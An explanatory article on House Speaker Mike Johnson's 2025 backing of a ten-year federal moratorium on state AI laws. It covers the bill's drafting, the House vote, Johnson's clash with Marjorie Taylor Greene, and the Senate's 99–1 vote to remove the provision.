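# Speaker Mike Johnson's backing of federal preemption of state AI laws

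## What the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws would have done

Mike Johnson, a Louisiana Republican who became Speaker of the US House of Representatives in October 2023, has argued since 2025 that Congress should stop states from regulating artificial intelligence (AI) separately. The House first passed a measure of that kind in May 2025, as a section of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The section would have barred states, counties and cities from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The moratorium never took effect, but much of the later argument over AI and the states concerned its wording.

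A Speaker has more control over the terms of a vote than over its result. The Speaker in effect picks the majority's members of the Rules Committee, which decides how long the House debates a bill and which amendments members may offer. In May 2025 the House had 220 Republicans and 212 Democrats, so Johnson could lose at most three Republican votes if everyone voted and every Democrat was opposed. The moratorium came from the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which released its draft on May 11. Johnson's recorded role that month was to bring the whole package to a vote and support it.

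### Preemption with and without federal rules

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can also explicitly displace state law, which lawyers call express preemption. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of the measure, classed the moratorium on state AI laws as express preemption.

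The moratorium would have taken away state AI rules without replacing them with federal ones. It set no safety standard for AI and directed no agency to write one. Preemption often does substitute federal rules for state ones. For example, the Food and Drug Administration's standards for medical devices displace differing state requirements, so manufacturers follow a single set of rules and patients are still protected. Under the moratorium, existing federal law would still have applied to AI, and Congress could have passed an AI statute at any point in the ten years, but the bill did not require it to.

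Supporters replied that Congress had preempted state laws before. Frazier and Thierer cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from putting multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce and put no federal tax in their place. They also cite the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which ended state regulation of airlines' rates, routes and services. Both are limited precedents. The 1998 act dealt with certain taxes, and the airline law left federal regulation of air safety in place. The moratorium would have suspended state rules about harms such as discrimination by software, when there was no federal AI regulator.

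The day after the House vote, *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) gathered comments from supporters and opponents. Justin Brookman of the consumer group Consumer Reports objected to preempting state protections at all, and more strongly to doing so in ambiguous terms with no federal substitute. Supporters also argued that stopping a "patchwork" of differing state laws would give Congress room to write its own, according to *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025). The bill had no deadline or trigger to ensure that Congress would do so.

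### The House text, clause by clause

Section 43201 of the bill, in the Congressional Record's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), would have given the Department of Commerce $500 million, available until September 30, 2034, to modernize federal information systems with commercial AI. It would also have barred states and their political subdivisions, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any of their laws or regulations "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems "entered into interstate commerce."

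The moratorium would have barred states from enforcing AI laws, but legislatures could still have passed them. Representative Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, made this point at a June 2025 hearing, MeriTalk reported. He also described the clause as a request for a pause, not a mandate, but the words "no State" and "may enforce" make it an order. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, agreed in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (2025) that states could still legislate, but thought they were unlikely to adopt laws they could not enforce. The ban had no exception for laws already in force. These would have stayed on the books but become unenforceable on the day the moratorium was enacted, and states that had not repealed them could have enforced them again after ten years.

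For "artificial intelligence" the drafters borrowed an existing definition from the U.S. Code: roughly, a machine-based system that pursues human-defined objectives by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. They then defined the three things that states could not regulate:

- AI model: a software component that applies AI and uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs.
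- AI system: any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs wholly or partly on AI.
- Automated decision system: any process of computation, whether built on AI, machine learning, statistics or data analysis, that boils its result down to something simple, such as a score or recommendation, "to materially influence or replace human decision making."

The last definition is the widest, because a system could meet it without using AI. A credit score built on ordinary statistics would seem to qualify. Cantwell counted 17 states whose privacy laws let consumers opt out of profiling, and expected the ban to suspend those provisions but not the rest of each law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, conceded in Hendrix's collection that the definitions arguably covered advanced spreadsheets. He thought this mattered little, because the practical question was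 whether a state law singled out AI. The definitions contain no such test, so his defense depends on the exceptions.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's first draft, *Committee Print* (2025), lacked the words about interstate commerce. Adding them probably narrowed the ban very little, since almost any commercial AI product crosses state lines. The change may have exempted laws about systems that a state builds for itself, which Cantwell also thought were outside the ban. For AI that state agencies buy, Cantwell expected states to lose the power to enforce their own procurement rules, but MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* listed laws guiding state agencies' use of AI among those likely to survive.

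The exceptions came in a "rule of construction," an instruction to courts on how to read the ban. It protected the enforcement of:

- (A) any law that
  - (i) has the primary purpose and effect of removing legal obstacles to AI, easing its deployment or operation, or streamlining procedures such as licensing and zoning so as to help its adoption;
  - (ii) places no substantive requirement on AI (design, data handling, documentation, civil liability and so on), unless federal law imposes it or a generally applicable law imposes it in the same manner on non-AI systems with comparable functions; and
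  - (iii) charges no fee or bond, unless the charge is reasonable, cost-based and the same for comparable non-AI systems; or
- (B) any provision of a law, to the extent that violating it carries a criminal penalty.

A law of general applicability applies to everyone and does not single out AI, such as a fraud or negligence rule. Supporters relied heavily on this exception when they argued that the state-law moratorium would leave people protected. The exception was poorly drafted. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union, also in Hendrix's collection, pointed to the "and" joining the three conditions under (A), which ordinarily means that a law must meet all of them. A civil rights statute that treats AI the same as everything else would fail condition (i), because its primary purpose is not to facilitate AI, and so would not qualify for the exception.

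Frazier and Thierer instead read the conditions as alternatives, so that meeting any one would exempt a law. But on that reading, a law that charges no fee meets condition (iii), so nearly every state AI law would be exempt and the ban would cover almost nothing. The drafters most likely meant to protect laws that help AI and, separately, laws that treat it like other technology. They did not write that, and a court would have had to decide how far to correct the wording.

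### Three state laws under the text

The moratorium would clearly have stopped Colorado from enforcing its 2024 AI Act for ten years. As Cantwell summarized it, the act required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, beginning on February 1, 2026. The ban covered the act because it regulates AI systems by name. The exceptions would not have applied, because the act restrains AI instead of easing its deployment, places duties on AI that comparable software does not bear, and makes those duties civil rather than criminal. Cantwell and Chilson, though on opposite sides of the debate, agreed on this effect; Cantwell listed the act among the laws the moratorium would block, and Chilson welcomed that result. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also supported the moratorium, according to a spokesman cited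 in *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*, a report from the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

Under exception (B), prosecutors could still have brought charges under a state law that makes it a crime to distribute AI-generated sexual images of a real person without consent. The committee's May 11 draft had no such exception, and prosecutors could well have lost the use of the law under that version. But the words "to the extent" in the exception meant that one part of a statute could survive while another was blocked, and Cantwell expected victims to lose their right to sue for damages. That outcome was uncertain because the ban restrained states and their subdivisions, not private plaintiffs. However, a state court would have to grant the damages, and the ban listed civil liability among the forbidden requirements.

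The same distinction between civil and criminal penalties applied to election laws. Fortune (2025), citing a tracker by the watchdog group Public Citizen, reported that half of the states had laws on AI deepfakes in political campaigns by May 2025. Arizona's law carried a civil penalty, so Cantwell listed it among those the state would no longer be able to enforce. The exception for criminal penalties was not limited to serious offenses or existing crimes, so a state could have tried to keep a civil AI rule by adding a criminal penalty to it.

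An ordinary fraud statute forbids getting money by deceit, whatever the means. If a swindler cloned a grandson's voice to persuade a pensioner to wire money, exception (B) would protect a criminal prosecution. A civil action by the state attorney general is a harder case, and it raises the question of whether a fraud law "regulates" AI at all. Venzke argued that it could, just as a speed limit regulates trucks and scooters without singling out either. Frazier and Thierer respond by citing the presumption against preemption, under which courts hesitate to displace the states' traditional powers unless Congress has made that purpose clear. They acknowledge that lawyers dispute whether the presumption applies to express preemption.

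If a court had sided with Venzke, the state would have needed the exception for general laws, which would have required a favorable reading of the "and." It would also have had to show that the statute treats non-AI systems with "comparable functions" the same way. Brookman noted that some things AI does, such as making realistic deepfakes, have no earlier counterpart. This should not have kept fraud law from qualifying, since people deceived each other by telephone long before voice cloning. The civil fraud law would probably have survived, because few judges would conclude from such muddled wording that Congress had suspended fraud law for anyone who used AI.

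Other general laws would have been at greater risk of preemption. Bullock (2025), writing for the Institute for Law & AI in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, gives the example of Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The act protects musicians from unauthorized copying of their voices by any technology, but legislators clearly passed it because of AI. Bullock found little case law on what "generally applicable" means in this setting and expected courts to disagree.

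### Why it was in a budget bill, and how the House passed it

Republicans put the moratorium in a tax bill because of the Senate's voting rules. Most contested bills there need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats. Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass budget measures by simple majority. But the Byrd rule lets any senator object to "extraneous" matter in a reconciliation bill, including provisions that do not change federal spending or revenue and provisions whose budget effect is merely incidental to some other aim. Keeping such a provision takes 60 votes, the same number needed to overcome a filibuster.

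Supporters relied on the $500 million to argue that the moratorium satisfied that rule. Chilson said the moratorium's purpose was to make sure this money was well spent. The connection is thin, because the money was for federal computers, while the ban would have bound every state and reached laws on matters as remote from federal computing as campaign advertising. Before the House committee debated the language, Accounting Today's *AI regulation ban tucked into GOP tax bill* judged it unlikely to meet the Senate's standard. Senate Republicans later rewrote it around broadband funding.

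The Byrd rule does not bind the House, where the difficulty was getting enough votes. Shortly before midnight on May 21, 2025, the majority called up House Resolution 436, which set the terms of debate for the package. The resolution, printed in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), waived all points of order, treated a revised text as already adopted, and allowed two hours of debate and one motion to send the bill back to committee. Members could not offer amendments on the floor, so the House never voted on the state-law moratorium by itself. The resolution passed 217–212, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday May 21st 2025* (2025).

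The House passed the bill at 6:54 a.m. on May 22, 2025, by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting "present." The vote appears in the Congressional Record under May 21 because the House was still in the previous day's session. All 212 Democrats voted no, as did Republicans Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio. Johnson voted yes, and with one fewer yes vote the bill would have failed on a tie. *House Passes ‘Big, Beautiful’ Budget Bill* (Caldwell, 2025) reported that Johnson said afterwards he had asked Senate Republicans to change the bill "as little as possible" because that would make the final version easier to pass.

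The vote is poor evidence of how many members wanted preemption, because the bill also covered taxes, Medicaid and border security. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted yes, later said she had not known the AI provision was in the bill.

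## Johnson's defense of the moratorium against Marjorie Taylor Greene, June 2025

Greene turned against the AI provision on June 3, 2025, twelve days after voting for the bill that contained it. She wrote on X that she had not known about pages 278–279 of the bill and "would have voted NO if I had known this was in there." She said she would oppose the bill when it returned from the Senate unless senators removed the provision, according to NewsNation's *Rep. Marjorie Taylor Greene says she’ll oppose Trump’s budget bill over AI*. Johnson then had to defend the moratorium on state AI laws to a member of his own party whose vote he might need.

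### The exchange, June 3 to June 9

The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Johnson Says Hotly Contested Provision Will Stay Tucked Away* reports that Greene told reporters she had learned of the provision from other people's posts on X. In Latin Times' *Marjorie Taylor Greene Admits She Didn’t Read Trump Spending Bill*, she said she had missed it because members receive the full text very close to the vote. That is a fair complaint about large bills, but the Energy and Commerce Committee had published its draft of this provision on May 11, eleven days before the House voted.

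On June 4 a reporter for The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, asked Johnson whether he would remove the moratorium to accommodate Greene. "No, I've been talking to Marjorie about that," he answered. Asked whether he would at least adjust it, he said, "I like it in its current form." Greene scoffed as she watched a video of the exchange in her office (Caldwell, 2025, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). She said her talks with Johnson had been "limited" because members had returned from recess only the day before.

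The next day Greene chaired part of a hearing on the government's use of AI. The transcript, *The Federal Government in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (House Oversight Committee, 2025), records her reading the provision aloud and calling it "a pause for 10 years in federalism." She asked the five witnesses whether they supported federalism and whether they could predict AI one, five or ten years ahead, which none could. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had co-written the supporters' guide to the moratorium, sided with Johnson by name. Bruce Schneier, a Harvard security expert invited by the Democrats, called the provision "nutty." Greene finished by promising to vote no because of the provision. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, agreed that "somehow we missed" the ban and hoped the Senate would fix it.

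Greene also told the hearing that, as far as she knew, nobody in either party had raised the provision while the House was considering it. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, corrected her, saying that the committee's Democrats had debated the provision and offered an amendment to strike it. Trahan entered the recorded vote into the hearing record. The Dispatch described Greene's objection as the first significant vocal opposition among Republicans, although Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had already objected at a hearing in May.

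Outside the White House on June 9, a reporter asked Johnson whether he knew that the bill would leave AI unregulated in all fifty states for ten years. "Yeah, of course," he said, according to Roll Call's transcript, *Press Briefing* (2025), adding that he had spoken the night before with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI. He repeated his warnings about China and state regulation, but he no longer insisted on the House wording. He said the Senate was looking at "the scope and the duration of the pause" and that he would wait to see the result. Senate Republicans had published a rewrite on June 5, so he had little to gain by defending the original.

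### What Greene's vote was worth

Greene probably could not have sunk the bill alone, although it passed by only 215 votes to 214. Two Republicans, Andrew Garbarino and David Schweikert, had missed the roll call by accident, and Johnson joked that the real margin was 217–214, according to the Washington Examiner's *The five House Republicans who didn’t vote for Trump’s ‘big, beautiful bill’*. If both had voted for it and Greene had switched sides, the bill would have passed 216–215. One more defection or absent supporter would then have defeated it.

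Greene threatened to vote against a bill that also carried the president's tax cuts and border funding, and if she did, Johnson could not lose another Republican vote. The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025) described several other Republicans who had second thoughts about the bill's contents. Dropping two pages on AI was a small concession for party leaders to make to keep her vote.

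Greene also risked little by making the threat. The Senate was bound to amend the bill, which would give the House what she called "a second bite at the apple," and on June 3 she told reporters that people had "reassured" her the provision would be removed. When the revised provision passed a Senate procedural review later that month, she again opposed it, calling it a "POISON PILL" in The Daily Signal's *‘Big, Beautiful Bill’ Could Be Killed by This Under-the-Radar Disagreement*.

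Johnson countered Greene by citing Trump's support: "I know the president supports it in its current form," he said on June 4. That support gave Republicans reason to expect pressure from the White House, but it had no bearing on whether the policy was sound. Greene did not answer the point directly. She professed loyalty to Trump but kept her pledge to vote no, and she asked where the provision had come from, since White House staff had written the bill "hand in hand" with House committees. *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Hotly Debated on Hill* (Caldwell, 2025) reports that Sacks defended the provision against her on X. He called for a "moderate and innovation-friendly regulatory regime at the federal level," which the House text did not create.

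### National security and the classified analysis

Johnson's main argument was that if fifty states each "hyperregulate" AI, American companies will develop it more slowly and China will overtake the United States, which would be dangerous. Greene said that "destroying federalism" so that an industry could grow was "the most irresponsible thing we could do as lawmakers." She did not deny that the two countries were in a race.

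Most of the June 5 witnesses accepted the premise about China too. Four of the five agreed that the United States must have AI dominance, and only Schneier said no. (The printed transcript credits Thierer with calling the US–China arms race "an overblown metaphor," but the words are almost certainly Schneier's, because Thierer had just answered the same question by urging that American products lead the world.)

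The claim that state laws slow development is the weaker step in the argument. Thierer made the best case for it in written testimony to the Energy and Commerce Committee. He argued that confusing state mandates would crush small AI companies and weaken the country's geopolitical position, and that a federal "learning period" would give innovators breathing space. Bhavin Shah, who founded the AI company Moveworks, told Greene that he supported states' rights but that young companies needed help navigating fifty states. MeriTalk reported that the witnesses generally agreed that a patchwork could limit innovation.

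The cost to small companies is a real concern, but it fits poorly in an argument about China, because the American developers closest to the frontier are mostly large or very well funded and can afford compliance lawyers. The ban also went far beyond that argument. It would have reached civil laws on campaign deepfakes and perhaps credit scores built on ordinary statistics, which have little to do with how fast American laboratories train new models. National security might justify stopping states from regulating the development of the most capable systems, but Johnson did not explain why it required blocking other state AI regulation.

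Johnson said that part of the explanation was secret. Some of the analysis, he told The Daily Signal, "you have to receive in the SCIF," a secure room for classified material, and on June 9 he mentioned a classified briefing that he wished everybody could hear. The public cannot check what such a briefing contained. Officials have given Congress briefings of this general kind. Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says* described one for about 70 senators in July 2023, though nothing connects it to the analysis Johnson had in mind. A public version of the China argument was also available, for instance at the House Select Committee on the CCP's June 25 hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), subtitled "Why U.S. AI Must Lead."

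At most, the classified briefing would have strengthened the part of Johnson's argument that Greene had not disputed. Classified material could well show that China's AI programs are further along, or more threatening, than the public knows. It is much less likely to show what a Colorado statute costs an American software company, because the statute is public and the company is free to publish its costs. Two Republican senators, Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri, also opposed the moratorium, and senators can receive classified briefings too.

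### "Deep blue states" and the patchwork

Johnson warned on June 4 that "deep blue states" might stifle AI with regulation, "as they're prone to do," and on June 9 he named California. Greene answered that governors would want AI jobs, so most would have "very few laws or regulations." She said other states would regulate more and had the right to do so.

Republican states were passing AI laws as well. In 2025, Texas enacted the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, written by Republican Representative Giovanni Capriglione. When the law firm Goodwin (2025) introduced the act to its clients, it said red states were "joining the fray." Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025) classed the act among laws that prohibit particular uses of AI, and also listed measures from Arkansas, Kentucky and Montana. MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal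 Preemption* noted that seventeen Republican governors later cited such laws when they asked Congress to drop the moratorium. *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite President Trump’s Opposition to State-Level Laws* (2026) described new laws in two Republican states, Ohio and Utah, in 2026.

Winters and Weiland (2025) tallied state AI bills in *Debunking The Deregulators*, a report for the Consumer Federation of America, which favors AI regulation. Of 1,065 bills active in 2025, governors had signed 219 by August 11, and 136 of those (62%) were in states that Trump had won. California ranked first or second for bills introduced but only twelfth for bills signed. The August cutoff helps their case, because California's governor signs most of the year's bills in September and October. The tally also counts a law that sets up a task force the same as one that binds every developer in the state.

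A narrower count is more useful and gives Johnson some support. *Patchwork or Consensus*, from the conservative Institute for Family Studies, found rules specifically for companies that develop or deploy AI in 33 of 276 enacted laws, spread over 12 states, only "a few" of them red. Johnson was therefore roughly right that the rules most likely to burden AI companies came from Democratic states, but wrong to suggest that fifty conflicting regimes existed or were close. The institute did not think its figures proved there was a dangerous patchwork, though it was still open to carefully limited federal preemption.

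Johnson made two complaints about state AI laws without separating them. One was that the laws were inconsistent, which any single national standard would fix, even one as strict as California's. The other, illustrated by his example of California, was that some of the laws were too strict. Supporters can plausibly reply that the number of states doesn't matter, since a company that sells nationwide may have to build its product to suit the strictest large state. But that reply is about strictness, because if every company followed California's rules, there would be no patchwork, and Johnson's objection would be that the rules were too heavy.

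Greene told the hearing that people in her manufacturing district would go hungry if Georgia could not make laws to protect their jobs from AI. The district's unemployment rate was 2.8%, according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *MTG says again she will oppose Trump's Big Beautiful Bill* (2025), and she feared it could become one of the highest in the country. But a state that regulated lightly to attract AI companies would probably do little to protect those workers.

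### Whether the moratorium took away states' rights

Johnson told The Daily Signal that the moratorium left states' rights intact, because states could still enact criminal statutes and generally applicable laws. The House text did protect criminal penalties, but its poorly worded exception for general laws might have covered few of them. According to Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025), existing anti-discrimination laws and state attorneys general would likely matter more where federal oversight was absent, but the drafting put these tools in doubt.

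Even if courts had read the exception as broadly as Johnson did, his conclusion would not follow, because states could still have prosecuted crimes but would have lost the power to enforce their own civil rules on AI. Colorado could not have enforced its AI Act, and Texas probably could not have enforced its new act either, since its penalties are civil.

Greene overstated her case as well. When Thierer told her that federalism was "a two-sided coin" of states' rights and interstate commerce, she replied that the Constitution had only one side, "state rights or none." The Constitution also gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and Congress has preempted state laws many times without ending federalism. Whether it should preempt state AI laws was a question of policy.

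Johnson's wording on June 9 was better suited to that question. He called himself "a fierce guardian of states' rights" but said AI was one of "a handful of issues" that had to be handled federally. Here he admits that states would give something up and claims that the exchange is worth it. The claim is reasonable because AI products cross state lines, provided that Congress then handles the issue.

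### A promise of federal law

Johnson said on June 4 that "there's a federal response that's appropriate here." Greene replied, "I haven't read that bill yet." Johnson did not name a bill, and none was before her. She refused to give up state authority in return for a promise of federal legislation.

Five days later Johnson gave a fuller answer, that "Congress needs time to do this right." The argument has some merit, because state rules become harder to displace once agencies enforce them and companies have rebuilt products around them, so a pause could keep a national standard possible. But this justifies only a short pause, and the House had chosen ten years, or five full Congresses. A two-year limit would have met the same need, and so would a ban that took effect only when Congress passed its own law. At the June 5 hearing, Thierer unintentionally gave a reason to doubt that more time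 would produce a law. He wanted Congress to deal with data privacy before AI, and observed that it had debated a basic privacy law for decades without passing one, despite broad bipartisan agreement.

Greene also said, "We don't know what AI is going to be," and every witness she asked agreed. A state can amend a bad law at its next session, which weakens any argument by the moratorium's supporters that legislators who cannot foresee a technology will regulate it badly. Under the moratorium, no state could have enforced a new civil rule aimed at AI for a decade. Some harms had already appeared. PolitiFact, examining the provision that June, cited the suicide of a 14-year-old Florida boy after long conversations with a chatbot, and the spread of apps that produce fake nude images of real people, including children.

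Congress could have ended the moratorium early, but that would have been harder than creating it. A later bill to set federal AI standards could not ordinarily have used reconciliation and would have needed 60 votes in the Senate. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, made the same point about any new attempt at preemption outside the budget process. AI companies would also have had less reason to help find those votes, because the House bill would already have given them relief from state law, the main thing Congress can offer them in return for accepting federal rules. In May, before Greene had read the provision, Blackburn had concluded that Congress should pass its own preemptive law before blocking state laws.

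## How the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1

Senate Republicans could not safely keep the House's flat ban on enforcing state AI laws, because it was vulnerable under the Byrd rule. However, a provision that changes neither spending nor revenue can still qualify under the rule if it changes "the terms and conditions under which outlays are made," according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025). Congress can therefore attach a condition to federal money, as long as the condition relates to that money.

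The House text was a poor fit for reconciliation. Lawfare argued that ten years of preemption could hardly be a necessary condition of spending $500 million on federal computer systems. It compared the ban with a minimum wage increase that Democrats tried to pass through reconciliation in 2021. The Senate parliamentarian, the nonpartisan official who advises the chamber on its rules, found the budget effects of that increase "merely incidental," although the Congressional Budget Office expected them to be substantial.

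### A condition on broadband money

Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, published a rewrite on June 5, 2025. It replaced the House's flat ban with an offer of $500 million for AI infrastructure to states that paused their AI regulations, according to Roll Call's *AI regulation moratorium dropped in Senate budget package* (2025). The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which already had $42.45 billion to help states extend high-speed internet. According to Inside Global Tech (2025), the House's ban would probably have violated the Byrd rule, and the link to federal spending made a favorable ruling easier to get.

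The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, cleared Cruz's provision on the weekend of June 21, so it would not need 60 votes. She then reopened her review because Democrats had objected that the text put the whole $42 billion at risk. On June 25 she met Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat. The next day Cantwell told reporters that MacDonough had asked Cruz to rewrite the provision, according to The Hill's *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in ‘big, beautiful bill’*.

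On June 27 Senate Democrats announced the Senate parliamentarian's second decision, which allowed the provision as long as its conditions applied only to the new $500 million (Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025)). Cruz welcomed the decision without mentioning that limit. "The issue is settled," he said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, which called the program optional and listed endorsements from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers and other groups.

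### What a state would have lost by keeping its AI laws

If only the new $500 million was at risk, a state such as California or Colorado could have turned down its share, about $10 million if divided evenly, and kept enforcing its AI laws. But if states could also lose the existing $42.45 billion, roughly $850 million each, few governors could have taken that risk.

The text seemed to put the larger sum at risk for any state that accepted the smaller one. If a state received any of the new money and then broke the pause, the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds awarded" to it, and the text did not limit this to the new funds. Wesley Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, said in *Could Artificial Intelligence Regulation Fight Doom 'Big, Beautiful Bill'?* (Caldwell, 2025) that a state that took "a single dollar" of the new funding would expose its entire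 BEAD grant. Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, thought in *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* that a court would most likely read the text that way too. They noted that the problem was still in the bill on the afternoon of June 30, three days after MacDonough's second decision.

Arnold and Bullock found another risk for states that took the money. Under the provision, these states could not "enforce" their AI laws, and courts had read similar words in the Airline Deregulation Act as allowing companies to sue. An AI company could therefore have asked a judge to block a state law even if the Commerce Department did nothing. The two lawyers doubted that letting companies sue complied with the Byrd rule, since a company's right to sue is not a condition of a grant between two governments.

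Cantwell said the provision forced states to choose between enforcing AI protections and accepting BEAD funding. She overstated this, because a state that refused the new money would have kept both its laws and its existing grant. But a state would have had to notice, before accepting the new money, that doing so also put its existing grant at risk, and the sponsors were telling states that only $500 million was involved.

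Linking the provision to broadband funding helped it through the procedural review but gave Republicans a new reason to oppose it. Hodges warned that the states most likely to lose internet funding were rural and Republican. Axios (2025) reported that some Republican senators shared the concern and that others thought their own states had AI laws worth keeping.

### The Republican governors' letter

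Seventeen Republican governors, a majority of the country's total, wrote to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and to Johnson on June 27, the day of MacDonough's second decision, asking them to strip the provision from the bill before it reached Trump. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary in his first term, led the effort. The other signers came from the South (Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Tennessee), the Midwest (Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska and the Dakotas) and the West (Alaska, Idaho, Montana, Utah and Wyoming). They included Jeff Landry of Louisiana, Johnson's state, and Brian Kemp of Georgia, Greene's state. Greg Abbott of Texas, Cruz's state, did not sign.

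The Republican governors praised the rest of the bill and said they shared Trump's aim of American dominance in AI. But they objected that the provision would suspend protections their states had already passed, citing Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah law requiring that people be told when they are dealing with AI. States would be left waiting, they wrote, for "as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress." They also complained that Congress was "burying" the provision without a proper public debate.

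The governors' letter described the provision as if it were still the flat ban, saying Congress would strip every state of the right to regulate AI "in any way." By then, a state could keep that right by declining the new money, and the text had exceptions for general laws. The governors' objection to the lack of federal rules was much stronger and applied equally to the House and Senate versions.

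The letter also made it harder to present the dispute as one between Washington and Democratic states. Johnson had warned about "deep blue states," but seventeen governors from his own party were defending AI laws that they or their colleagues had signed. Attorneys general from 40 states also opposed the provision, according to Cantwell's account in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

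### The five-year compromise

Cruz tried to save the provision by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, its best-known Republican critic in the Senate. Blackburn's main concerns were children's safety online and the musicians of Nashville, whose voices AI can copy. The two senators agreed on new language on June 29. The Congressional Record (2025) prints it as amendment 2602, and it changed the provision in three main ways:

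- The pause would last five years instead of ten.
- The exception for generally applicable laws would name examples: laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness.
- Those laws would be protected only if they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden."

The amendment also fixed the worst drafting error in the House bill. To qualify for the exception, a general law no longer had to have the purpose of helping AI. But the amendment dropped the House's separate exception for criminal penalties, so a state that had made it a crime to distribute AI-generated sexual images would have had to argue that its statute was a general law about child abuse or a person's likeness.

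The burden test was the weakest part of the deal. Almost any rule burdens the company that has to follow it, and the amendment did not define how much burden was too much. Critics quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* expected technology companies to challenge nearly every state law in court. The amendment also left laws written only for AI vulnerable. A statute on chatbots that befriend children is about child safety, but a court could easily have decided that it was not "generally applicable" because it singles out AI. The amendment kept the clause on "grant funds awarded," so a state that took the new money would still have put its older broadband grant at risk.

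Blackburn abandoned the deal on the evening of June 30, about a day after agreeing to it. In a statement to MeriTalk, she said the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and could let large technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed preemptive laws of its own on children's safety and online privacy. She had taken much the same position in May and departed from it when she agreed to the deal.

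She was also under pressure from the right. The Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) described a campaign by conservative activists, children's safety groups and state officials. Mike Davis, one of the activists, went on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. He said he had also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral.

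### The vote to strike

Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, Cruz announced on the Senate floor that the deal was over. He said that Trump had approved of the compromise and that it "would have passed easily." He said its opponents were China, Governor Gavin Newsom of California and various groups on the left, but did not mention the seventeen Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate use a voice vote, which would have left no record of how each senator voted, to adopt Blackburn's amendment striking the whole provision. He said many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter."

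Blackburn asked for a recorded vote on her one-line amendment, number 2814, which Cantwell cosponsored. In her speech, she said Congress had failed to pass laws on online privacy and on AI copies of people's voices and faces, while the states had acted. The clerk announced at 4:24 a.m. that senators had voted 99 to 1 for the amendment, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina against, according to the Senate Press Gallery's log (2025).

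Far fewer than 99 senators were convinced opponents of preemption. Cruz voted to strike the provision he had defended for a month. Once he had withdrawn the compromise, a vote to keep the provision meant supporting the ten-year version, which he had just tried to replace and which seemed certain to lose. Republican colleagues who voted to keep it would have gone on record against their own governors and gained nothing. The Center for American Progress, though it opposes preemption, also declined to read the result as 99 senators rejecting a ban on state AI laws, citing how Republicans had crafted the provision to satisfy the reconciliation rules.

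Probably about half the Senate really opposed the provision. All 47 members of the Democratic caucus were against it, so an amendment to remove it needed four Republicans. Blackburn and Josh Hawley of Missouri had objected publicly, and Susan Collins of Maine joined the effort to strike it, according to Inside Privacy. If Blackburn had kept to the deal, opponents would have needed at least two more Republicans. The deal could well have passed, though Cruz may have exaggerated in claiming it would have done so easily. Scott Kohler of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, wrote two days after the vote that the bill "very nearly" restricted the states' power over AI (Kohler 2025, *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?*).

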